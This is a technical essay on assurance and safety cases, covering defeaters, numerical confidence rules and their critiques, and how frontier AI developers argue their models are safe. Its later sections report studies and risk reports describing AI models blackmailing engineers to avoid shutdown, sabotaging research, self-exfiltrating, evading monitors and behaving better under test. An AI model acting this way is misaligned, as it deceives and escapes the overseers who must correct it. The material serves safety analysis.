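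The counter program from IronFleet, the verified distributed system described earlier, shows how two defeaters might work. Its developers did not use Assurance 2.0, but the faults and the results below are real:

- Claim: the server adds exactly one to the counter for each request.
  - Evidence: the verification tool's report that the code satisfies its specification.
  - Defeater about the tool: it may report success although the prover has crashed.
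    - Test: give it a program that asserts something false.
    - Result: with the prover crashing, the false program passes, which confirms the defeater.
  - Defeater about the specification: it may allow one request to count twice.
    - Test: disable the code that handles duplicate requests, and verify the program again.
    - Result: the altered program passes, which confirms the defeater.

The developers can answer the defeater about the tool by repairing the tool and repeating the test. If the tool now rejects the false program, this refutes the defeater. A subtler bug in the prover might remain. An independent checker would reduce that doubt, and the developers could treat what is left as a residual doubt.

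The developers could resolve the defeater about the specification by adding the missing requirement and redoing the proof, but not by using a better tool. They could also narrow the claim to what the specification covers and leave each application to remove duplicates, or they could accept the doubt as residual. Accepting it might be reasonable for counting visits to a web page but not for moving money between bank accounts, so the same defeater can be classified differently in different products.

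Until they do one of these things, the top claim is unsupported, although it happened to be true of the original server. The record also contains only the defeaters that someone has thought to raise, and in IronFleet's case it took outsiders to raise them.

### Deductive steps or a separate confidence argument

Many safety engineers think that real safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. In 2011, Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed an approach that suits this view, with two separate arguments linked at the relevant points. The safety argument covers how the system controls its hazards, and the confidence argument contains the reasons for trusting each item of evidence and each step in the safety argument.

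A safety case might step from "we have controlled every hazard we identified" to "the airplane is acceptably safe". Hawkins and colleagues can accept this step as inductive and discuss in the confidence argument how thoroughly the engineers searched for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby make the step deductive by adding a sideclaim that the engineers found all the hazards. The evidence for the sideclaim might be that the engineers diligently followed a well-accepted method. But diligent engineers can miss a hazard, so the doubt has moved to the step from that evidence to the sideclaim, which is as uncertain as the original step was.

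The positions are therefore closer in practice than they sound. Bloomfield and Rushby also let authors keep a step that falls short of deduction if they acknowledge the gap and manage it as a doubt. The choice still affects what a reviewer can object to. A reviewer can reject a deductive step by describing a situation in which the subclaims are true and the conclusion is false. For the Nimrod, a reviewer could point to fuel entering the bay from outside when the case considered only leaks within it. Someone defending an inductive argument could reply that the conclusion is still likely, and the two would then have to agree on how likely is enough.

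Keeping the reasons for confidence separate also makes the main argument shorter than it would be with sideclaims and refuted defeaters, which suits Haddon-Cave's call for succinct cases. But a busy reader may stop after the safety argument and never learn how weak its evidence is. Kelly himself warned of a similar problem, a diagram that contains the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and merely refers the reader to the hazard log.

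A reasonable compromise is to require deductive steps wherever an argument divides a claim into parts, because omitting a part can mean overlooking a hazard. Steps from evidence to claims are inductive in either system, and authors may as well say so.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Engineers sometimes want to express confidence in a whole case as a number, to compare two arguments or decide where more evidence would help most. Both words and numbers can mislead decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on calculated risks although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

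Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods of calculating a number for confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. They looked for evidence that each method worked, reproduced its published example where they could, and made small changes to see whether the results stayed plausible.

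Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result as covering all twelve, but the other three did not pass the test either. Two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

One counterexample concerns an argument that a system is safe because two hazards have been eliminated. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the calculated confidence in the system's safety was 89.5%. Graydon and Holloway then cut the 85% to 0.01%, representing an engineer who was almost certain that the list was incomplete, and the result fell only to 86.4%.

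Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier rules had a different fault. One multiplied the confidences of all the subclaims, so that ten subclaims at 99% gave about 90%. Deleting five of them raised the result to 95%, as if removing half the argument had made it stronger. In a report dated 29 December 2025, they replaced these rules for general use with a set that depends on why a claim has several subclaims. The last column shows the results for subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

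| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent methods address the same doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average the confidences, weighted by each part's share of the risk | 86.5% |
| Each relies on the ones before it | Multiply the confidences, each assuming that the earlier subclaims are true | 76.1% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 90% |

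The average uses weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. In the third row, the second and third confidences rise to 89% and 95% once the earlier subclaims are assumed true. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate that rule with the steps for shutting down a dangerous AI system. For more complex dependencies, they recommend a belief network like the one for test oracles in the previous section. The choice of rule can affect the result more than the figures do. An assessor who wrongly treats related subclaims as independent will get a result that is much too high.

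### When a second method lowers confidence

The rule for independent methods works as follows. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. The doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two methods fail independently, only

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

of the doubt remains, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But independence is a sideclaim and needs its own assessment. The rules multiply the result by confidence in the sideclaim, here 90%:

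0.995 × 0.90 = 0.8955

The total is about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby say this shows that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But the total is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the developer would appear to have lost confidence by running a second analysis that found nothing wrong.

This happens because multiplying by 90% gives no credit at all in the cases where the methods are not independent. Yet if the static analysis merely repeated what testing had established, the tests would still provide their 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for overlapping subclaims gives exactly that figure. Combining the two possibilities gives

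0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%

This assumes that a lack of independence would not also cast doubt on the tests. If it does, perhaps because both methods rely on the same faulty model of the program, the right figure is lower. The sideclaim should therefore state whether its failure only removes the benefit of combining the methods or also undermines the methods.

### Whether the new rules answer the critique

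The new rules handle the list of hazards well because they multiply the whole result by confidence in the sideclaim that the list is complete. Confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in the sideclaim is 85%, and almost zero when it is 0.01%.

Another counterexample has 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one. If the strong ones are at 99%, the weak one is at 10% and all have equal weight, the new average is still about 94.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that one weak subclaim among many barely changes the formula's result. They reply that nobody should calculate a number until reviewers have judged the argument sound, and that no reviewer would judge a subclaim at 10% to be true.

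That reply depends on the reviewers, because the formula itself provides little protection. The formula also doesn't specify what the average means. If the system will face one of 20 equally likely hazards, the average of 94.6% is the chance that it will cope. But safety cases often include the claim that every hazard is under control. The average is the wrong figure for that claim, because the chance that all 20 subclaims are true cannot exceed the 10% for the weakest.

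Graydon and Holloway also showed that dividing a subclaim can change the average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the simple average rises to 90.9% because every subclaim has the same weight. If the assessor bases the weights on risk instead, the ten parts share the original half of the weight and the average stays at 72.5%.

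Graydon and Holloway's main complaint in their report was that nobody had shown that these calculations give trustworthy answers when working engineers use them. Bloomfield and Rushby offer derivations and examples but no trial with assessors, so the complaint still applies. They present the numbers as a supplement to reviews and logical checks. The numbers may be good enough for comparing arguments, but it would be a mistake to approve an airplane because its score had passed 95%.

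One use of such a number needs less precision. Let P be the chance that the argument is correct. The overall risk is then

P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 95% and the risk of an accident is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is correct and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Looking for errors in the argument would then be more useful than refining the calculation inside it.

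### What trials have found

Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test any of the 12 methods on people. In the first, Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski asked 31 master's students to assess steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When students assessed the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's predictions differed from the students' answers by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the method on the same data. Matching the students' answers also doesn't show that those answers were right.

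The second was a survey by Sunil Nair and colleagues. They presented another method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. The experts may have wanted to be supportive after watching the presentation, and they had no results to base an opinion on. In a 2025 study by Simon Diemert and colleagues, practitioners doubted whether a careful assessment could be "reduced to a number".

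Neither test measured whether people found flaws already known to the researchers. To measure this, researchers could plant errors like those in the Nimrod case in several realistic arguments. They would give some reviewers ordinary instructions, ask others to search for defeaters, and count the errors found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Without such comparisons, the case for defeaters rests on reasoning and on individual projects. The work at CERN shows that engineers can apply eliminative argumentation to a large real system, but not that it finds more faults than a good conventional review. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the systematic use of defeaters is new and needs further evaluation.

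There is even less evidence on language models as reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby took part in experiments in which models such as ChatGPT translated the claims in a case into a notation that other software could analyse. This may help to catch inconsistent wording, but the software still cannot check whether a claim is true. The results for formal specifications, described earlier, are more direct evidence. AI systems helped to find real flaws in the CLEVER benchmark, but an AI judge also approved faulty specifications for VERINA.

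A specification for a small program is much easier to review than a safety case, because the reviewer can compare it with a short description of the problem. A model that had the Nimrod's maintenance records could probably have noticed that 30 leaks a year did not fit the claimed rate. It could not have discovered from the documents alone that the bay had no fire equipment. The Nimrod case would now be a poor test of a model, because the Review is public and the model may have learned the answers in training.

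## Frontier AI: which claims the present evidence supports

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases, or similar documents, for their models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. A safety case for a frontier model has to support the same four claims as one for a reactor or an incubator, but it is much harder to tell which claim a piece of evidence supports.

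### Why the claims run together

Engineers could check the incubator thermostat's program against its control rule, and the control rule against its requirement. The nearest thing Claude has to a specification is a prose document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that also expresses the company's intent for how Claude should behave. Anthropic uses the document in training too, so changing it can change the product. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained on documents discussing a specification of this kind before being fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed, so the examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

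A frontier model consists of billions of numbers set by training rather than instructions written by programmers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". Researchers could prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks because the networks were small, their inputs were physical quantities such as distance and speed, and a table listed the right advice. No such table exists for requests to review a contract or repair a program, and a faster computer would not produce one.

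The table also helped the ACAS Xu developers tell a faulty network from a badly chosen property. Suppose a nurse asks a language model what dose of a drug is fatal, and it refuses to answer. The developer may have chosen the wrong goal, or written guidance that does not achieve its goal. The model may have learned the wrong lesson from good guidance. Or the developer may have wrongly assumed that few people who ask such questions are nurses. A fault in any of the four claims could explain the refusal, and each fault would need a different correction.

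The assumptions are especially hard to check because developers sell a general model as a component for products they have never seen. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, which is why the FAA certifies software only as part of a particular airplane or engine. By the same reasoning, much of the hazard analysis for a language model falls to the companies that build products with it.

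### One developer's claims under the four headings

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic uses. Misalignment means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic makes eight main claims to support its conclusion that the risk is low.

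Anthropic does not use the four headings. The sketch below sorts its main claims under them and reconstructs the measured and useful claims:

- The requirements match the intent: blocking the eight routes is enough.
  - Evidence: Anthropic's own search for other routes.
  - Measured claim: the search found no other important route.
  - Useful claim: there is no other important route.
  - Attendant doubt: the people searching may share a blind spot.
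- The assumptions match the world: the risk from people who deliberately make a model misaligned is low.
  - Evidence: reasoning about how hard this would be and who would want to do it.
  - Measured claim: the attackers Anthropic considered lack the means or the motive.
  - Useful claim: a successful attack is unlikely.
  - Attendant doubt: Anthropic may have overlooked an attacker or misjudged a motive.
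- The specification meets the requirements: the safeguards, as designed, would probably stop a misaligned model in time.
  - Evidence: tests of the monitoring, and an argument about repeated attempts.
  - Measured claim: the monitors catch a certain share of test cases.
  - Useful claim: they would catch a real attempt before it caused a catastrophe.
  - Attendant doubt: a real attempt may not resemble the test cases.
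- The implementation meets the specification: the trained models have no severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
  - Evidence: assessments of the models, experience with earlier ones, and experiments in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave.
  - Measured claim: the assessments found no severe misalignment.
  - Useful claim: there is none.
  - Attendant doubt: a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

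Anthropic's opening claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine the checks on a model without detection. This claim is a sideclaim for much of the other evidence, across more than one heading, because a clean test is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden the problem. Experience with earlier models and assessments of the new ones both depend on it, so they are not fully independent lines of evidence. As with the two legs of the Sizewell B case, their agreement adds little if the shared assumption is false. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and puts stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations.

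The evidence supports some claims about the models' conduct better than others. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects their behaviour across many kinds of situations. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference makes statistical sense. If a developer ran 10,000 varied scenarios, a pervasive fault would almost certainly appear. But even if no serious failure occurred, the 3/n bound would still allow a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. Even that bound holds only if the conversations resemble the scenarios.

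The argument about safeguards assumes that a misaligned model would have to try more than once, so that monitors would catch at least one attempt. With invented figures, if monitors catch 30% of attempts and the model makes ten, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

This requires the attempts to be independent. If the model always uses a method that the monitors cannot recognise, they are no more likely to catch it in ten attempts than in one.

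Test results for a safeguard can also cover less of it than readers suppose. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on an earlier model, Anthropic corrected the report's account of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard. The red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system.

### Evidence from outside the argument

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from very low to low. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. One of these reports came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Chinese business news article *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) describes a test in which the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access with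 its safeguards removed. The model carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

This is evidence against the claim about the model's conduct, but it is not direct evidence about the safeguards, because the institute had removed them. It also shows why a case should state the two claims separately, since an argument that relies on both becomes weaker when either fails, even if no catastrophe follows.

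Another failure involved ordinary software. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used the company's models for eleven months with the filters for dangerous biological information turned off. According to 吕, the cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, and about 50,000 contractors had unfiltered access. The same setting switched off logging, so normal monitoring did not reveal the gap. A later review found no evidence of misuse, but the strength of that finding depends on which records survived.

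Nobody can yet write an exact specification for everything a language model should do, but "every exchange with a contractor passes through the filter" is exact enough to test. Engineers could regularly use a contractor's account to send a harmless message that the filter should block, and raise an alarm if it gets through. Fonseca and colleagues used the same kind of check when they gave IronFleet's verification tool a program that should fail. Reviewers of a model's safety case can therefore demand much stronger evidence about the software around the network than about the network itself.

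### When the tests stop measuring

Anthropic also argues that its models cannot yet take over its own research, a step that could make AI progress too fast to control. Part of the evidence comes from a test of 449 real problems from the company's research and engineering. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, and Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. A gap of 22 percentage points on 449 problems is far too large to be chance, so Model 2 clearly scores below 85%. Whether this shows that the model cannot take over the research depends on whether 85% is the right threshold, and that figure is a judgement.

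Comparisons between models cast some doubt on the test too. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the 54.8% of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although a broader index that Anthropic uses put Mythos 5 well ahead. The lower score may be due to chance, or the test and the index may measure different abilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. A test that nearly every model passes cannot rule out that a new model is more capable than the last.

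This weakens inability arguments, AI developers' term for arguments that a model is safe because it cannot do serious harm. Anthropic (2026) had already found in February that ruling out one research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It began publishing reports on sabotage risk so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument about research risk in Anthropic's February 2026 report, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support its finding that the risk is very low. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, this makes the claim unsupported but not false. METR's tests of the later Fable 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the research risk was low.

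### Training for the test: "Teaching Claude Why"

Experiments at Anthropic show how much a measured claim about a model's conduct can differ from the useful one. In 2025, the company's researchers placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training models not to do this.

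The obvious way is to train a model on scenarios like those in the test, with examples of good responses. The other data sets were much less like the test. In one, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the model is no longer the one under pressure. Another combined documents about the constitution with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The figures below come from Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, ice-ice-bear (2026) and passages of Anthropic's account that skybrian quotes:

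| Training data | Similarity to the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like scenarios, with good responses only | Close | Blackmail fell from 22% to 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | Close | Blackmail fell from 22% to 3% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | Distant | Matched the gain from about 85 million tokens of test-like data |
| Constitution documents and stories | Distant | Misbehaviour fell by more than two-thirds |

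The advice data achieved the same gain with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better results on an automated assessment that the researchers had kept out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not improve results in separate audits as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

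The tests measure whether a model rarely blackmails people in these scenarios, but the more useful claim is that it behaves well under pressure in general. Good and Turing's formula measures how strongly a pass supports that claim by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of passing if the claim is true and the chance if it is false. In an invented example, a model trained on test-like cases has a 95% chance of passing whether or not it behaves well elsewhere, so a pass is no evidence for the general claim. Another model, trained only on advice, has a 95% chance of passing if its good behaviour is general and a 30% chance if it is not. The base-10 logarithm is then about 0.5, which is modest support.

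An assurance case that cites a behavioural test should therefore record what the model's training data had in common with that test. The separate audits need the same care, because if developers keep choosing training methods by their audit results, training gradually becomes fitted to the audits too.

Even a good audit covers only the situations its designers invent. A year after the blackmail experiments, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more kinds of failure in new simulations: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later results, and coaching whistleblowers.

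### A trial of Assurance 2.0

Most of these judgements use words such as "unlikely" and "low". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the words with numbers by applying Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The top claim was that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It had two subclaims, that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

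Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. They combined the confidences by multiplying them, and also by a more cautious rule that adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which is safe however the components are related. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, each component needed 99.3%:

- Multiplying: 0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%
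- Adding the doubts: 100% − (7 × 0.7%) = 95.1%

The rules nearly agree because the doubts are small. They give very different answers in an example about taking a dangerous function offline, which has confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%:

- Multiplying: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 22%
- Adding the doubts: 52% + 19% + 44% = 115%, which leaves a confidence of zero

A total of zero means that these three figures alone cannot guarantee any confidence that taking the function offline will succeed. It doesn't mean that failure is certain. With doubts this large, a decision-maker learns more by asking why one confidence is only 48% than by arguing about whether the total should be 22% or zero.

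A complete case would be far more demanding than the fragment. By the multiplication rule, an argument with 100 necessary components would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can justify even 99.3%, especially for judgements about uncertain future events. In a case about cyberattacks, for example, an assessor may have to judge what attackers will attempt with a new model. Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim might ease the problem. A developer could also make a weaker top claim, such as that damage above a stated sum has less than a stated chance of occurring, and argue for that percentage inside the case.

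Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in individual components using a version of the Delphi method, with language models in place of the usual panel of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't show that they are accurate. Models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent specialists. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to obtain credible numbers. They thought the process still improved the case because it forced them to look for doubts, and they recommended bringing in outsiders to attack the argument.

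### Guaranteed safe AI

"Guaranteed safe AI", proposed in 2024, is a family of approaches that aims for a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, rather than inferring a model's safety from samples of its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as having three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded related work under the name Safeguarded AI.

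The proposal's "safety specification" is largely a requirement in the sense used here, since it concerns effects on the world. Its parts correspond to the four claims as follows:

| Claim | Part of the proposal | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements match the intent | Safety specification supplies the formal requirements | Review of whether they exclude everything people would regard as harm |
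| The assumptions match the world | World model supplies the formal assumptions | Measurements and experience of use |
| The specification meets the requirements | Verifier | Reasons to trust the verifier |
| The implementation meets the specification | Verifier | A check that the running system is the one verified |

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal's ambition but object that it covers only three of the eight steps they set out for critical systems: describing the environment, stating safety requirements and verifying the system. It omits hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most prone to failure. They accept that these steps may be implicit, but want them stated because errors in them have caused the accidents involving modern aircraft, including the two 737 MAX crashes.

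The guarantee can also be much stronger than the world model it depends on. As in the earlier calculation of overall risk, most of the danger may come from the chance that the world model omits something important, which a tighter proof would barely reduce.

One reply is to start with environments that are easier to describe. Nuclear engineers can define safe ranges of pressure, temperature and flow without modelling everything in the core, and a separate protection system can keep the plant within them. An AI system that proposes settings for such a plant could work behind a similar guard. The verifier would then check the guard or each proposed action, without having to prove anything about the network's billions of weights. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend strongly assured guards for components that are hard to verify. This approach works less well for a general assistant, because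 nobody has an exact description of harmful advice or of how people will respond to it.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven across the three parts. AI systems have become far better at producing proofs that a small program can check, as shown by the 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis. This makes the verifier's work more practical wherever there is an exact statement to prove. Writing that statement correctly is still difficult, since half of the human-written specifications for small programs in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably wrong. A specification of harm to people would be much harder to write.

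### What safety engineers object to

Other safety engineers doubt that AI developers are using safety cases properly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. Advocates often cite the method's record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports safety cases for AI only if developers also adopt the practices behind it.

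Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written about assurance cases made at the end of development, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release. In established industries, engineers start the case early in the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They use aviation as an example, where an airplane is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer's case should similarly explain choices about training data, model design and oversight while there is still time to change them.

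Feakins and colleagues also criticise the form of some arguments. In the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient. Such an argument is needed to get from a measured claim to a useful one, especially when the useful claim is as sweeping as "no risk". Feakins and colleagues fear that such cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision.

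Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This defends the method as it should work, but the Nimrod project showed that a team can claim to follow it and still collect very little evidence.

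Bloomfield and Rushby found a different gap in the safety policies of AI companies and governments in 2024. Except for guaranteed safe AI, the policies relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model further when tests revealed a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby compare using fine-tuning as a safeguard to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the component that nobody can verify is also the one expected to prevent the harm. They also thought the policies considered too few kinds of harm, focusing on malicious users and catastrophe and leaving out the effects of mediocre AI on jobs, work and trust in institutions. Anthropic's August report has a similarly narrow scope, though the company studies the effects on jobs separately.

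### How developers have responded

OpenAI has since accepted much of the objection about timing. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

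The guidelines also try to prevent paper safety. According to 卜's Chinese financial news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee must look for flaws in each case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of its intentions but not yet of its behavior.

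The dissenting report resembles the search for defeaters that Assurance 2.0 requires. Such a report would have made it harder for the adviser on the Nimrod to approve its safety case unread. But the dissenter works for the company that wants to finish the training run, so OpenAI's guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. METR's criticism of the February report shows that an outside reviewer can publicly reject a developer's argument.

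Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer can search a long document for contradictions and missing steps, and anyone can check the flaws it finds. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because the training that might have made the model misaligned also shaped the reviewer.
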